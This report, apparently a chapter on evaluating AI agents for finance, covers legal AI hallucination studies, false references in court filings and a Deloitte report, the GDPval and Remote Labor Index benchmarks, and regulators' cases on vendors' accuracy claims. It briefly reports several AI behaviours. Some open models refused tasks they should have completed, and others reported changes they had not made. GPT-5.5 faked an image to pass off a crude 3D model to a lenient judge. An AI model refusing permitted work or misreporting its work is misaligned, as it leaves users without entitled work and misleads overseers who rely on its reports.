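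A harness designed for one model may also work badly with another. In BitGN's *Open Models Research* (2026), the builder of Exoskeleton replaced the OpenAI model with various open ones, and the kinds of error changed. Some models refused tasks they should have completed, while others reported changes they had not made. If an agent in an alert queue reported an escalation it had never sent, a missed case would look as if it had been caught. A bank that changes the model therefore needs to rerun its old tests and also check the agent's actions in the bank's own systems.

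## Legal and policy research: tools sold as free of hallucination and reports with invented references

Legal and policy research depends on citations, which let readers check each claim against the statute, judgment or study behind it. Language models sometimes invent citations or misdescribe real ones, errors often called hallucinations. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing documents that contain such errors, so companies that sell AI for legal research have a strong incentive to promise that their tools avoid them.

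LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters has since bought, wrote that its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that the technology behind the company's Westlaw research tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". None of the companies had published evidence for these claims when Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

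The claims rested on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a tool searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer based on them. An agent that researches regulations may search many times, but it still has to find the right documents and read them correctly.

### What the Stanford study measured

The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, prepared 202 questions about US law. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The team registered the questions publicly before the test, so it could not keep only the ones the tools got wrong.

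The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer could correctly state that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They classed refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

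| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, a general chatbot model, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal tools did better, but GPT-4 had no access to a database or the web, and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

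The last column, calculated from the others, shows why a buyer needs more than one error rate. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, about 26% of answers as long as Westlaw's would contain an error (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' error rates.

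With 202 questions, the 95% interval for a 17% error rate is about 12% to 23%. The marking adds some uncertainty, since a fourth marker agreed with the original result on 41 of 48 answers. Neither source of uncertainty is large enough to make a claim of no hallucinations plausible.

These rates are now out of date. The 2025 journal version of Magesh and colleagues' paper reports the same rates because it uses the same tests from spring 2024. LexisNexis had released a new version of its tool by the end of April 2024, and both companies have since released other products.

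### The dispute over the Thomson Reuters product

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides instead of court decisions. Thomson Reuters objected in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had used the tool for a purpose it was not designed for. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about a different product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

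Both objections were fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It granted access after the first results came out. The Westlaw tool then answered more of the questions than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate. In those tests, two lawyers marked each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford questions included types its customers rarely asked. It also pointed out that the tool's homepage carried a warning about occasional inaccuracies.

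The choice of questions could explain part of the difference. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were deliberately challenging and that their results do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. But the tools also hallucinated often on general legal research questions, so unusual questions can't explain all of it. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or marked answers with the reply, so outsiders could not check the 90% figure. Even if the figure is right, and assuming errors are independent, a lawyer who asked ten questions would get ten accurate answers only about 35% of the time.

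LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the study found. It also explained that "linked" meant users could open the cited document through a hyperlink. This is a much narrower promise than most buyers would expect from the words "hallucination-free". LexisNexis nevertheless used the study in its marketing. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* highlights that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

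Dahn (2024), Thomson Reuters' head of Westlaw products, proposed dropping the word "hallucination" in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* He argues that people often use it to mean only fabrication, which is one type of error. A buyer would do well to ask for the rate of all errors, including citations to real sources that don't support the claim.

### How a real source can support a false claim

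Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and identified four causes. Some answers had more than one.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% | Defining the "moral wrong doctrine" from a source on moral turpitude, a different concept |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% | Using a tax court deadline to answer a question about bankruptcy |
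| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% | Presenting a defendant's announcement as the court's ruling |
| Accepting a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% | Explaining why a judge dissented from a ruling that she had joined |

Lexis+ AI's main problem was finding the right documents, while Westlaw more often misread documents that seemed relevant. A better language model might fix many of Westlaw's errors, but it would help less when the search returns the wrong law. False premises caused few errors in the main test because the tools usually corrected the user's mistake or declined to answer. The example in the table comes from an earlier trial.

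Overruled law provides the clearest examples of answers that link to real cases but are still wrong. Lexis+ AI described a California rule that let police search a car for a driver's identity documents and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but that case overturned the rule. In another answer, the tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that had struck the law down. Both links lead to real judgments on the right subject, so a reader would have to read the judgments to discover the mistakes.

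Legal databases also mark cases that later courts have rejected, but these marks do not catch every error. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it cited a case that was still valid and carried a positive symbol. But the answer relied on that case's description of a legal standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the system wrote the answer first and then left out citations to cases with a warning flag. If so, this safeguard removed the citations readers needed to check the claims most likely to be wrong.

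Checking a citation means establishing whether the source exists, contains the quoted words, still applies and supports the claim. Current AI is much better at the first of these checks than the last. *Legal Hallucination* tested an agent that checks citations in court filings. The agent reliably detected cases that did not exist, but struggled with misquotations, wrong page references and misrepresented content. The paper also tested eight ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 and found no consistent fall in the rate of false citations.

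### Comparing AI with lawyers

Vals AI, the company behind the Finance Agent Benchmark, published its first report on legal AI tools in February 2025 and another on legal research that October. For the October report, *VLAIR*, large law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and Vals AI later dropped one question as faulty. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

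The three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%. Lawyers from a US firm, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI, scored 69%. According to Alexi, one of the vendors, the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% on accuracy alone, ChatGPT 80% and the lawyers 71%.

ChatGPT could search the web in this test, which may be why it matched the specialist tools on accuracy. The specialist tools still scored an average of six points higher on source quality, which would matter to a firm that has to defend its advice.

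The comparison with lawyers is useful but narrow. The lawyers could not ask follow-up questions, and they lost marks when their shorter answers left out parts of the reference answer. They also received fewer scores of zero than the AI tools did, which suggests that their answers were more often incomplete than useless. An incomplete answer may do less harm than a confident wrong one, but the average score doesn't reflect this difference.

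Some of the report's other figures are hard to reconcile. Vals AI states that the AI tools beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and lost by an average of 9 points where the lawyers did better. These figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the published lead is between 5 and 9, so the overall scores are safer to use.

The largest vendors are missing from the benchmark. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis opted in, and vLex joined but withdrew before publication, according to an article on the legal technology site LawSites excerpted in Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from most of the February report after Vals AI wrote it, according to an article on Xira. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and some participants are its customers. If vendors with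 poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

The test also predates much of today's research by AI agents. Vals AI put each question as a single prompt in July 2025, and believed that none of the specialist tools had yet added Deep Research, a feature that searches and reads over many steps before writing a report. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, and longer reports would probably involve more such questions.

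Better tools can reduce the errors that reach the final document. LLRX describes a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool with legal retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced more false material.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

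In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte report on the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. The department had paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000) for the report. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed false references in it and alerted the media (Newsday, 2025).

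Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted words a Federal Court judge never wrote. Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI. In October the department uploaded a corrected version that left out more than a dozen of the original references and footnotes, according to an Australian Financial Review article copied in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

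In the corrected version, Deloitte stated that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, saying in PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report* that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. Deloitte's conclusions may well have rested on other work, such as its examination of the system. But if removing the sources did not change the conclusions, those sources were never evidence for them. To settle the matter, an independent reviewer would have to trace each recommendation to its supporting evidence.

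### When a review policy is not enough

Written policies don't necessarily prevent such errors. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for an emergency motion that contained AI hallucinations. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the opposing law firm found about 42 inaccuracies in the motion. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell had policies and training requirements for using AI, but that its staff had not followed them and a second review had missed the false citations.

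A single invented case should have prompted the firm to recheck the whole motion. A reviewer with only a 10% chance of noticing each of the 42 errors, independently of the others, would still have noticed at least one about 99% of the time (1 − 0.9^42). The reviewers probably opened few or none of the cited sources. A firm could guard against this by requiring the reviewer to record the passage that supports each citation.

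Who does the checking and what they look for also matter. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court criticised a lawyer who had left staff to check a brief prepared with CoCounsel, by then a Westlaw product. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court ruled that citing real cases did not excuse him, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

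A corrected brief can still contain the main error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which opponents pointed out false quotations in a brief. The lawyers responsible filed a new version the next day, but they only removed the quotation marks and kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, also by Brinsa, reports that a lawyer for the insurer State Farm wrongly believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and that it checked its own citations, and that invented authorities appeared across eight court filings.

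Checking AI output properly takes time, which reduces the benefit of using it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the law firm Paul Weiss tested one legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard measures of its efficiency, because reviewing the output took so much work. Firms' estimates of the time saved on drafting should include the time spent reading the sources.

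### How common are false references?

These incidents show that false references can get past review at large, well-resourced firms. It isn't possible to work out from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other AI-assisted documents these firms issued with no errors or with errors no one noticed.

The best-known count of court cases involving AI hallucinations is a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin. It listed 1,058 US cases by the start of June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). People without lawyers were responsible for about 60% of them. The count doesn't show how common the problem is, because that depends on the number of AI-assisted filings. The total would be about 1% of 100,000 such filings but about 0.01% of ten million.

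The count also depends on where people look. About 720 of the cases come from federal courts and 340 from state courts, although state courts handle far more cases, possibly because federal decisions are easier to find. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to check citations in a court filing, but nobody with a similar motive may ever read an internal compliance memo or a consultant's report. In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin said that keeping up the database was becoming too much, so a future slowdown in the count might not mean fewer errors.

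More people are using these tools, so a rising count does not prove that the tools are getting worse. November 2026 research linked by Stanford HAI found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection. Lawyers also make citation errors without AI. The checking agent in *Legal Hallucination* found several in briefs submitted to state supreme courts before language models existed.

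To measure the rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of documents. Doing the same for documents from before 2022 would show how many errors people made without AI. A firm could run a smaller version on its own memos, using the 3/n rule to decide how many to check.

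## From test scores to paid work: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and agents in production

Most of the tests described so far mark an agent's work against an answer key or a list of criteria. An employer also needs to know whether it could use the finished work, and how much checking and repair the work would need. Two benchmarks from October 2025 come closer to measuring this by comparing agents' work with that of paid professionals. Surveys and companies' own figures give some idea of what happens once firms start using agents.

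### GDPval: experts compare the finished work

OpenAI built GDPval from the work of 44 occupations, including financial analysts, accountants and compliance officers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet, and often reference files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Other experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled work by agents and professionals.

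The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39%. Both models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do much better.

Taken at face value, these results mean that agents were already close to experienced professionals in 2025 and now match or beat them on many kinds of document. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that he has used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. They may also be harder for a reviewer to notice.

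Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, because a comparison of two documents doesn't show how much damage the worse one would do. In about half of the ratings, the new expert found GPT-5's work usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% the expert preferred GPT-5's version. In about 29%, the expert found the work unfit for use, including 3% in which it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, for example by recommending fraud.

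GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use and just under 2% was dangerous. At that rate, a bank producing 1,000 credit memos a year would have about 18 dangerous ones. GPT-5's score would be the same whether each one cost the bank a thousand dollars or a million. The experts also rated only the losing work, so they would have missed a serious mistake in a document that looked better than the professional's.

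### How much time does an agent save?

GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. But someone has to review the result, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that this took an expert 109 minutes on average. If the work is not good enough, the expert then has to do the whole task, which takes 404 minutes. If M is the agent's time, R the review time, H the expert's time and w the agent's win rate, the expected time is:

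M + R + (1 − w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The time saved is therefore about 11%, not 99%. With a win rate of 80%, the same formula gives 194 minutes, a saving of about half. Even with an agent that always won, the task would take 113 minutes, nearly all of it spent on review. As agents improve, the time saved depends increasingly on how quickly people can check the work, and a firm legally accountable for the result can't simply skip that check.

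The calculation is a little unfair to the agent, because firms also review people's work, and an expert may only need to repair a bad draft. But it assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Complete instructions and five tasks per occupation

GDPval's tasks are easier to begin than most real work. The request contains the full context, and the agent delivers its work without discussion. In one experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find figures in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

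The researchers also excluded tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. An analyst investigating a money-laundering alert needs the customer's records and the bank's own systems, so the test leaves out much of compliance work.

The published set has only five tasks for compliance officers. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, an agent that succeeded at all five could still fail up to 45% of the time. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, but that doesn't increase the number of different tasks.

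### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built it with Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. They bought past work from freelancers and added some projects from other sources, for a total of 240. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000. Three evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

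The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. Across all agents, about 36% of submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupt, empty or unusable files.

Agents have since improved very quickly on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, from comparisons that Anthropic published, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client would still have rejected 141 of Fable 5.2's 240 projects, and the 95% interval for its score is about 35% to 48%.

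The agents have also had more resources. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a limit of $30 per project in the original tests. The Center for AI Safety later raised this to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. A firm that spends a few dollars on each task is unlikely to get the same results.

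Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree on about 94% of them. Agents now pass far more often, so it matters more whether evaluators can agree on which projects deserve to pass.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5 took both tests, and scored 39% on GDPval but 1.7% on the RLI.

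Marking standards are unlikely to explain the gap in scores, because GDPval's is stricter in one respect. Even usable work loses on GDPval if the professional's version is better. Going by the severity ratings, about 82% of GPT-5's work on GDPval was usable, but a client would have accepted hardly any of its freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Task length may explain some of the gap. The median task in GDPval's published set takes five hours, less than half as long as the median RLI project, and GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents did about as well on long RLI projects as on short ones.

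The kind of work probably matters most. Many RLI projects involve architecture, 3D models, video or audio, which require an agent to operate specialised programs and judge how the result looks or sounds. GDPval has more reports, slides and spreadsheets. The few RLI projects on which early agents succeeded included report writing and data retrieval, which are much closer to writing a credit memo than design work is. GDPval is therefore more relevant for a bank, and a low RLI score is a poor reason to reject an agent that only writes memos.

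*Remote Labor Index* has a stricter test of completeness than GDPval, since a missing file or an unusable format can make the whole project fail. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could do a whole job.

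The jump from 15.8% to 41.3% could reflect steady improvement in the agents. A pass-or-fail score can rise sharply when steady improvement brings many projects up to the passing standard at about the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, an MIT study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks and found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks instead of leaping ahead on a few. A firm that found an agent not quite good enough for a task in spring would therefore have reason to test it again in autumn.

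### Partial credit and usable work

Other tests of professional work give very different scores, partly because they treat unfinished work differently. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes tasks lasting several hours in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 75.5%.

In July 2026 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published much lower figures for somewhat older models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, they collected 1,490 assignments, including legal filings and financial models, from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. An agent failed an assignment if any deliverable was missing or incorrect. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, passed 26.2% of the assignments. On the hardest tier, which requires keeping track of many steps, the agents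 passed 2.6% on average.

Codex passed 8.6% of that tier, while Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed none. The tier may contain only 35 assignments, of which Codex passed three, since those numbers would fit the percentages PYMNTS reports. If so, the 95% interval for Codex's success rate would run from about 2% to 23%. The result is good evidence that these agents usually failed at such work, but weak evidence about which of them was best.

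Epoch AI, a research group, has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. A bank could run the same kind of test on its own closed files. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

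An agent can earn most of the points on a task and still produce work that an employer would not accept, as with the spreadsheets in MBABench-2.0.

### How companies run agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams about theirs. The survey ran from April to November 2025, and the researchers concentrated on the 86 respondents whose systems were in live use or a pilot. Finance and banking was one of the most common fields, covering 44% of the systems for which respondents named a field.

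Most of these agents have limited autonomy. In 68% of the systems, an agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of work in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, in that order. It decides how to do each part but can't change the sequence.

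Human review was also the most common way to evaluate agents in the survey. It was named by 74% of respondents, compared with 52% for an LLM judge and 42% for fixed rules, and many used more than one method. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 95% interval for the 74% figure is about 57% to 86%. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. Some sent the reviewers every answer in which the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives a team some chance of finding cases where the judge is confident but wrong.

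Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark of their own and relied on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. Regulated fields often had no public data to build one from, and one team took months to collect and label its own data. Feedback can also come too late to be useful. The team with the insurance agent learned of some errors only when a claim lost money or a patient's approval was delayed.

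Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks and could include only companies willing to talk, so teams whose agents had failed were probably less likely to take part. The researchers therefore warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study shows that teams consider reliability their main difficulty and deal with it by limiting what agents can do, but it has no error rates and can't show how well those limits work. The researchers are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could show this.

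### What banks' usage figures measure

Financial companies more often publish figures on how much they use agents. Hsu and colleagues cite three examples. At DBS, about 1,500 people use the bank's credit assessment agents. The American bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform, Eliza, which supports more than 125 live uses of AI. The payments company Stripe reports that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans.

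These figures are good evidence of adoption. Stripe's is the most informative, because an engineer has approved each change. But it doesn't include how many changes the engineers rejected. If they rejected 100 a week, the agents would look dependable, but at 5,000, most of the agents' work would be wasted. It also doesn't include how many of the merged changes later caused problems.

BNY's figure is the number of people who build agents, so it doesn't measure how well the agents work. The DBS figure is the number of users, who may be accepting the drafts almost unchanged or rewriting most of each one. Even the share of drafts that staff accept unchanged would be ambiguous, because a high share could mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading closely.

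Heavy use at a few large firms may not be typical either. PYMNTS reports that in its own research, only about 7% of US finance chiefs had used agents in live finance operations, mostly for structured, repetitive tasks with clear rules.

### What changes between the test and the job

An agent's results at work can differ from its test results for at least five reasons, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

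| What changes | Why it matters | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Data and context | Real requests leave things out, and real files are messy | Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse with shorter requests |
| Case mix | A firm's cases may be easier or harder than the test's | GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the RLI, which shows how large the effect can be |
| Permissions | Access to live systems lets an agent do more work and more harm | Pan and colleagues recorded the limits that teams set, but not their effect on errors |
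| Model updates | Instructions written for one model may not suit the next | Teams told Pan and colleagues that updates had broken their agents, without giving a rate |
| Human correction | Reviewers fix some mistakes and miss others | Patwardhan and colleagues measured review time, and Pan and colleagues how often people step in, but neither measured how many mistakes reviewers catch |

Permissions can make a live agent safer than its test score suggests. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access, so an agent could diagnose a fault but an engineer had to make the repair. A wrong diagnosis then wastes the engineer's time but doesn't damage the system.

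An agent's tools can change even when nobody decides to change the agent. Hsu and colleagues describe another Stripe platform that connects an agent to more than a thousand skills and tools, and lets teams continuously create and modify their own agents. An agent may therefore have quite different capabilities three months after passing a test.

Updating an agent's model can make automated checks less reliable, as well as the agent itself. The Center for AI Safety built an LLM judge for the RLI and adjusted it until its average pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators'. The judge was then too lenient on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude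 and untextured. A judge would have to inspect the 3D file to catch this.

The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between two agents. But a bank that used it to monitor quality could upgrade its agent, see the pass rate double or triple, and wrongly conclude that staff could check the agent's work less. The bank would need people to mark a fresh sample after every upgrade.

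Firms can't always choose when to change models. According to The Decoder, the Center's first published score for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model. One team in Pan and colleagues' study kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken its agent, but this works only while the old models remain available.

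Human correction may be the largest difference of all. The agent in the earlier example gets each of fifty steps right 98% of the time, so with nobody checking, it completes about 36% of its runs without an error. If a person checks after every ten steps, as in many of the systems Pan and colleagues studied, and repairs 80% of the faulty stretches, about 83% of the results are error-free ((1 − 0.183 × 0.2)^5). If the reviewer repairs only half of the faulty stretches, the share is about 62%.

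The agent is equally good in all three cases. A firm that saw 83% in live use and removed the reviewer to save money would soon be back at 36%. To measure how much the agent contributes to a good result, the firm could keep each of the agent's original drafts with its corrected version and have an independent expert grade a random sample of both.

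## Vendors' accuracy claims and what outside checks found

Buyers of AI agents often see a vendor's accuracy figure long before any evidence for it. Since 2024, US authorities have examined several such figures, along with broader claims about what AI products can do. The main reviews came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law; and the Texas Attorney General.

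| Company | Work | Claim | What the authority found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Investment advice | AI that predicts which companies are "about to make it big" | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Investment advice | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay | Legal documents | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested its service against human lawyers | $193,000 payment and limits on advertising |
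| Pieces Technologies | Clinical notes | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | The figure was "likely inaccurate", which Pieces denies | Must explain such figures for five years |
| Workado | Detecting AI-written text | 98.3% accuracy | The figure came from tests on academic text | Must have evidence for its claims |
| Nate | Online shopping | 93–97% success without a person | People did nearly all the work | Charges pending at last report |

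The first three cases concern regulated financial or legal work, and Pieces sells to hospitals. Workado and Nate are included as comparisons because their cases give the most detail on how an accuracy figure can mislead.

### Claims with no test behind them

According to the SEC (2024), Delphia told clients for about four years that its AI learned from their data to choose investments, a capability it did not have. The SEC also found that Global Predictions advertised expert forecasts by AI and a tax-saving service it did not offer. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. These cases concerned whether the technology existed, so they provide no error rates.

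DoNotPay's case bears more directly on reliability. The company offered "ironclad" contracts and an AI check of small businesses' websites for breaches of federal and state law. The FTC charged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay also settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

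The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* explains that the order requires DoNotPay to have competent and reliable evidence before it compares any of its online products to any type of professional. The requirement would apply to an "AI accountant" from the company as well as to its "robot lawyer".

The FTC can act against a claim because the seller lacked evidence for it, without measuring how often the product fails. An order against a vendor is therefore a poor guide to its product's error rate. The absence of an order is an even poorer guide, because the authorities have examined very few products.

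### Workado's 98.3%

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model behind Workado's product for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published their test results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from those tests on academic text, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, on which Workado had run no tests.

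The students also published results for non-academic text. On a mix of human and AI writing, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. If both figures come from the same test and half the texts were AI-written, the model correctly recognised about 96% of the human-written ones (2 × 74.5 − 53.2), so it would rarely have accused a human author.

These two measures are easy to confuse. The FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate" when it announced the case, but gave the same figure as the detection rate in its complaint. It also compared the product to a coin toss in the complaint, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human-written texts. An agent that closed money-laundering alerts with the same results would escalate few alerts unnecessarily but miss nearly half of the real cases.

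The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes an order that requires Workado's evidence to be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. The company must also describe that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. This remedy is useful to buyers because a customer who read that the test had used research abstracts could have seen the problem without statistical training.

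### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General investigated its advertised rate of severe hallucinations and concluded that its accuracy figures may have deceived hospitals. Pieces settled, but told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, so the true rate remains in dispute.

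By the 3/n rule, Pieces would need about 300,000 checked summaries without a severe error to support its claim. At five minutes each, the checking would take 25,000 hours. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. That is enough to supply the sample, but the total is not evidence that the summaries were correct.

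The advertised rate also means little without a unit. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 in the 5.4 million, while one per 100,000 statements would mean about 2,700 if each summary contained 50 statements. The rate also depends on which errors count as severe, and Pieces pointed out that the industry has no common scale for this.

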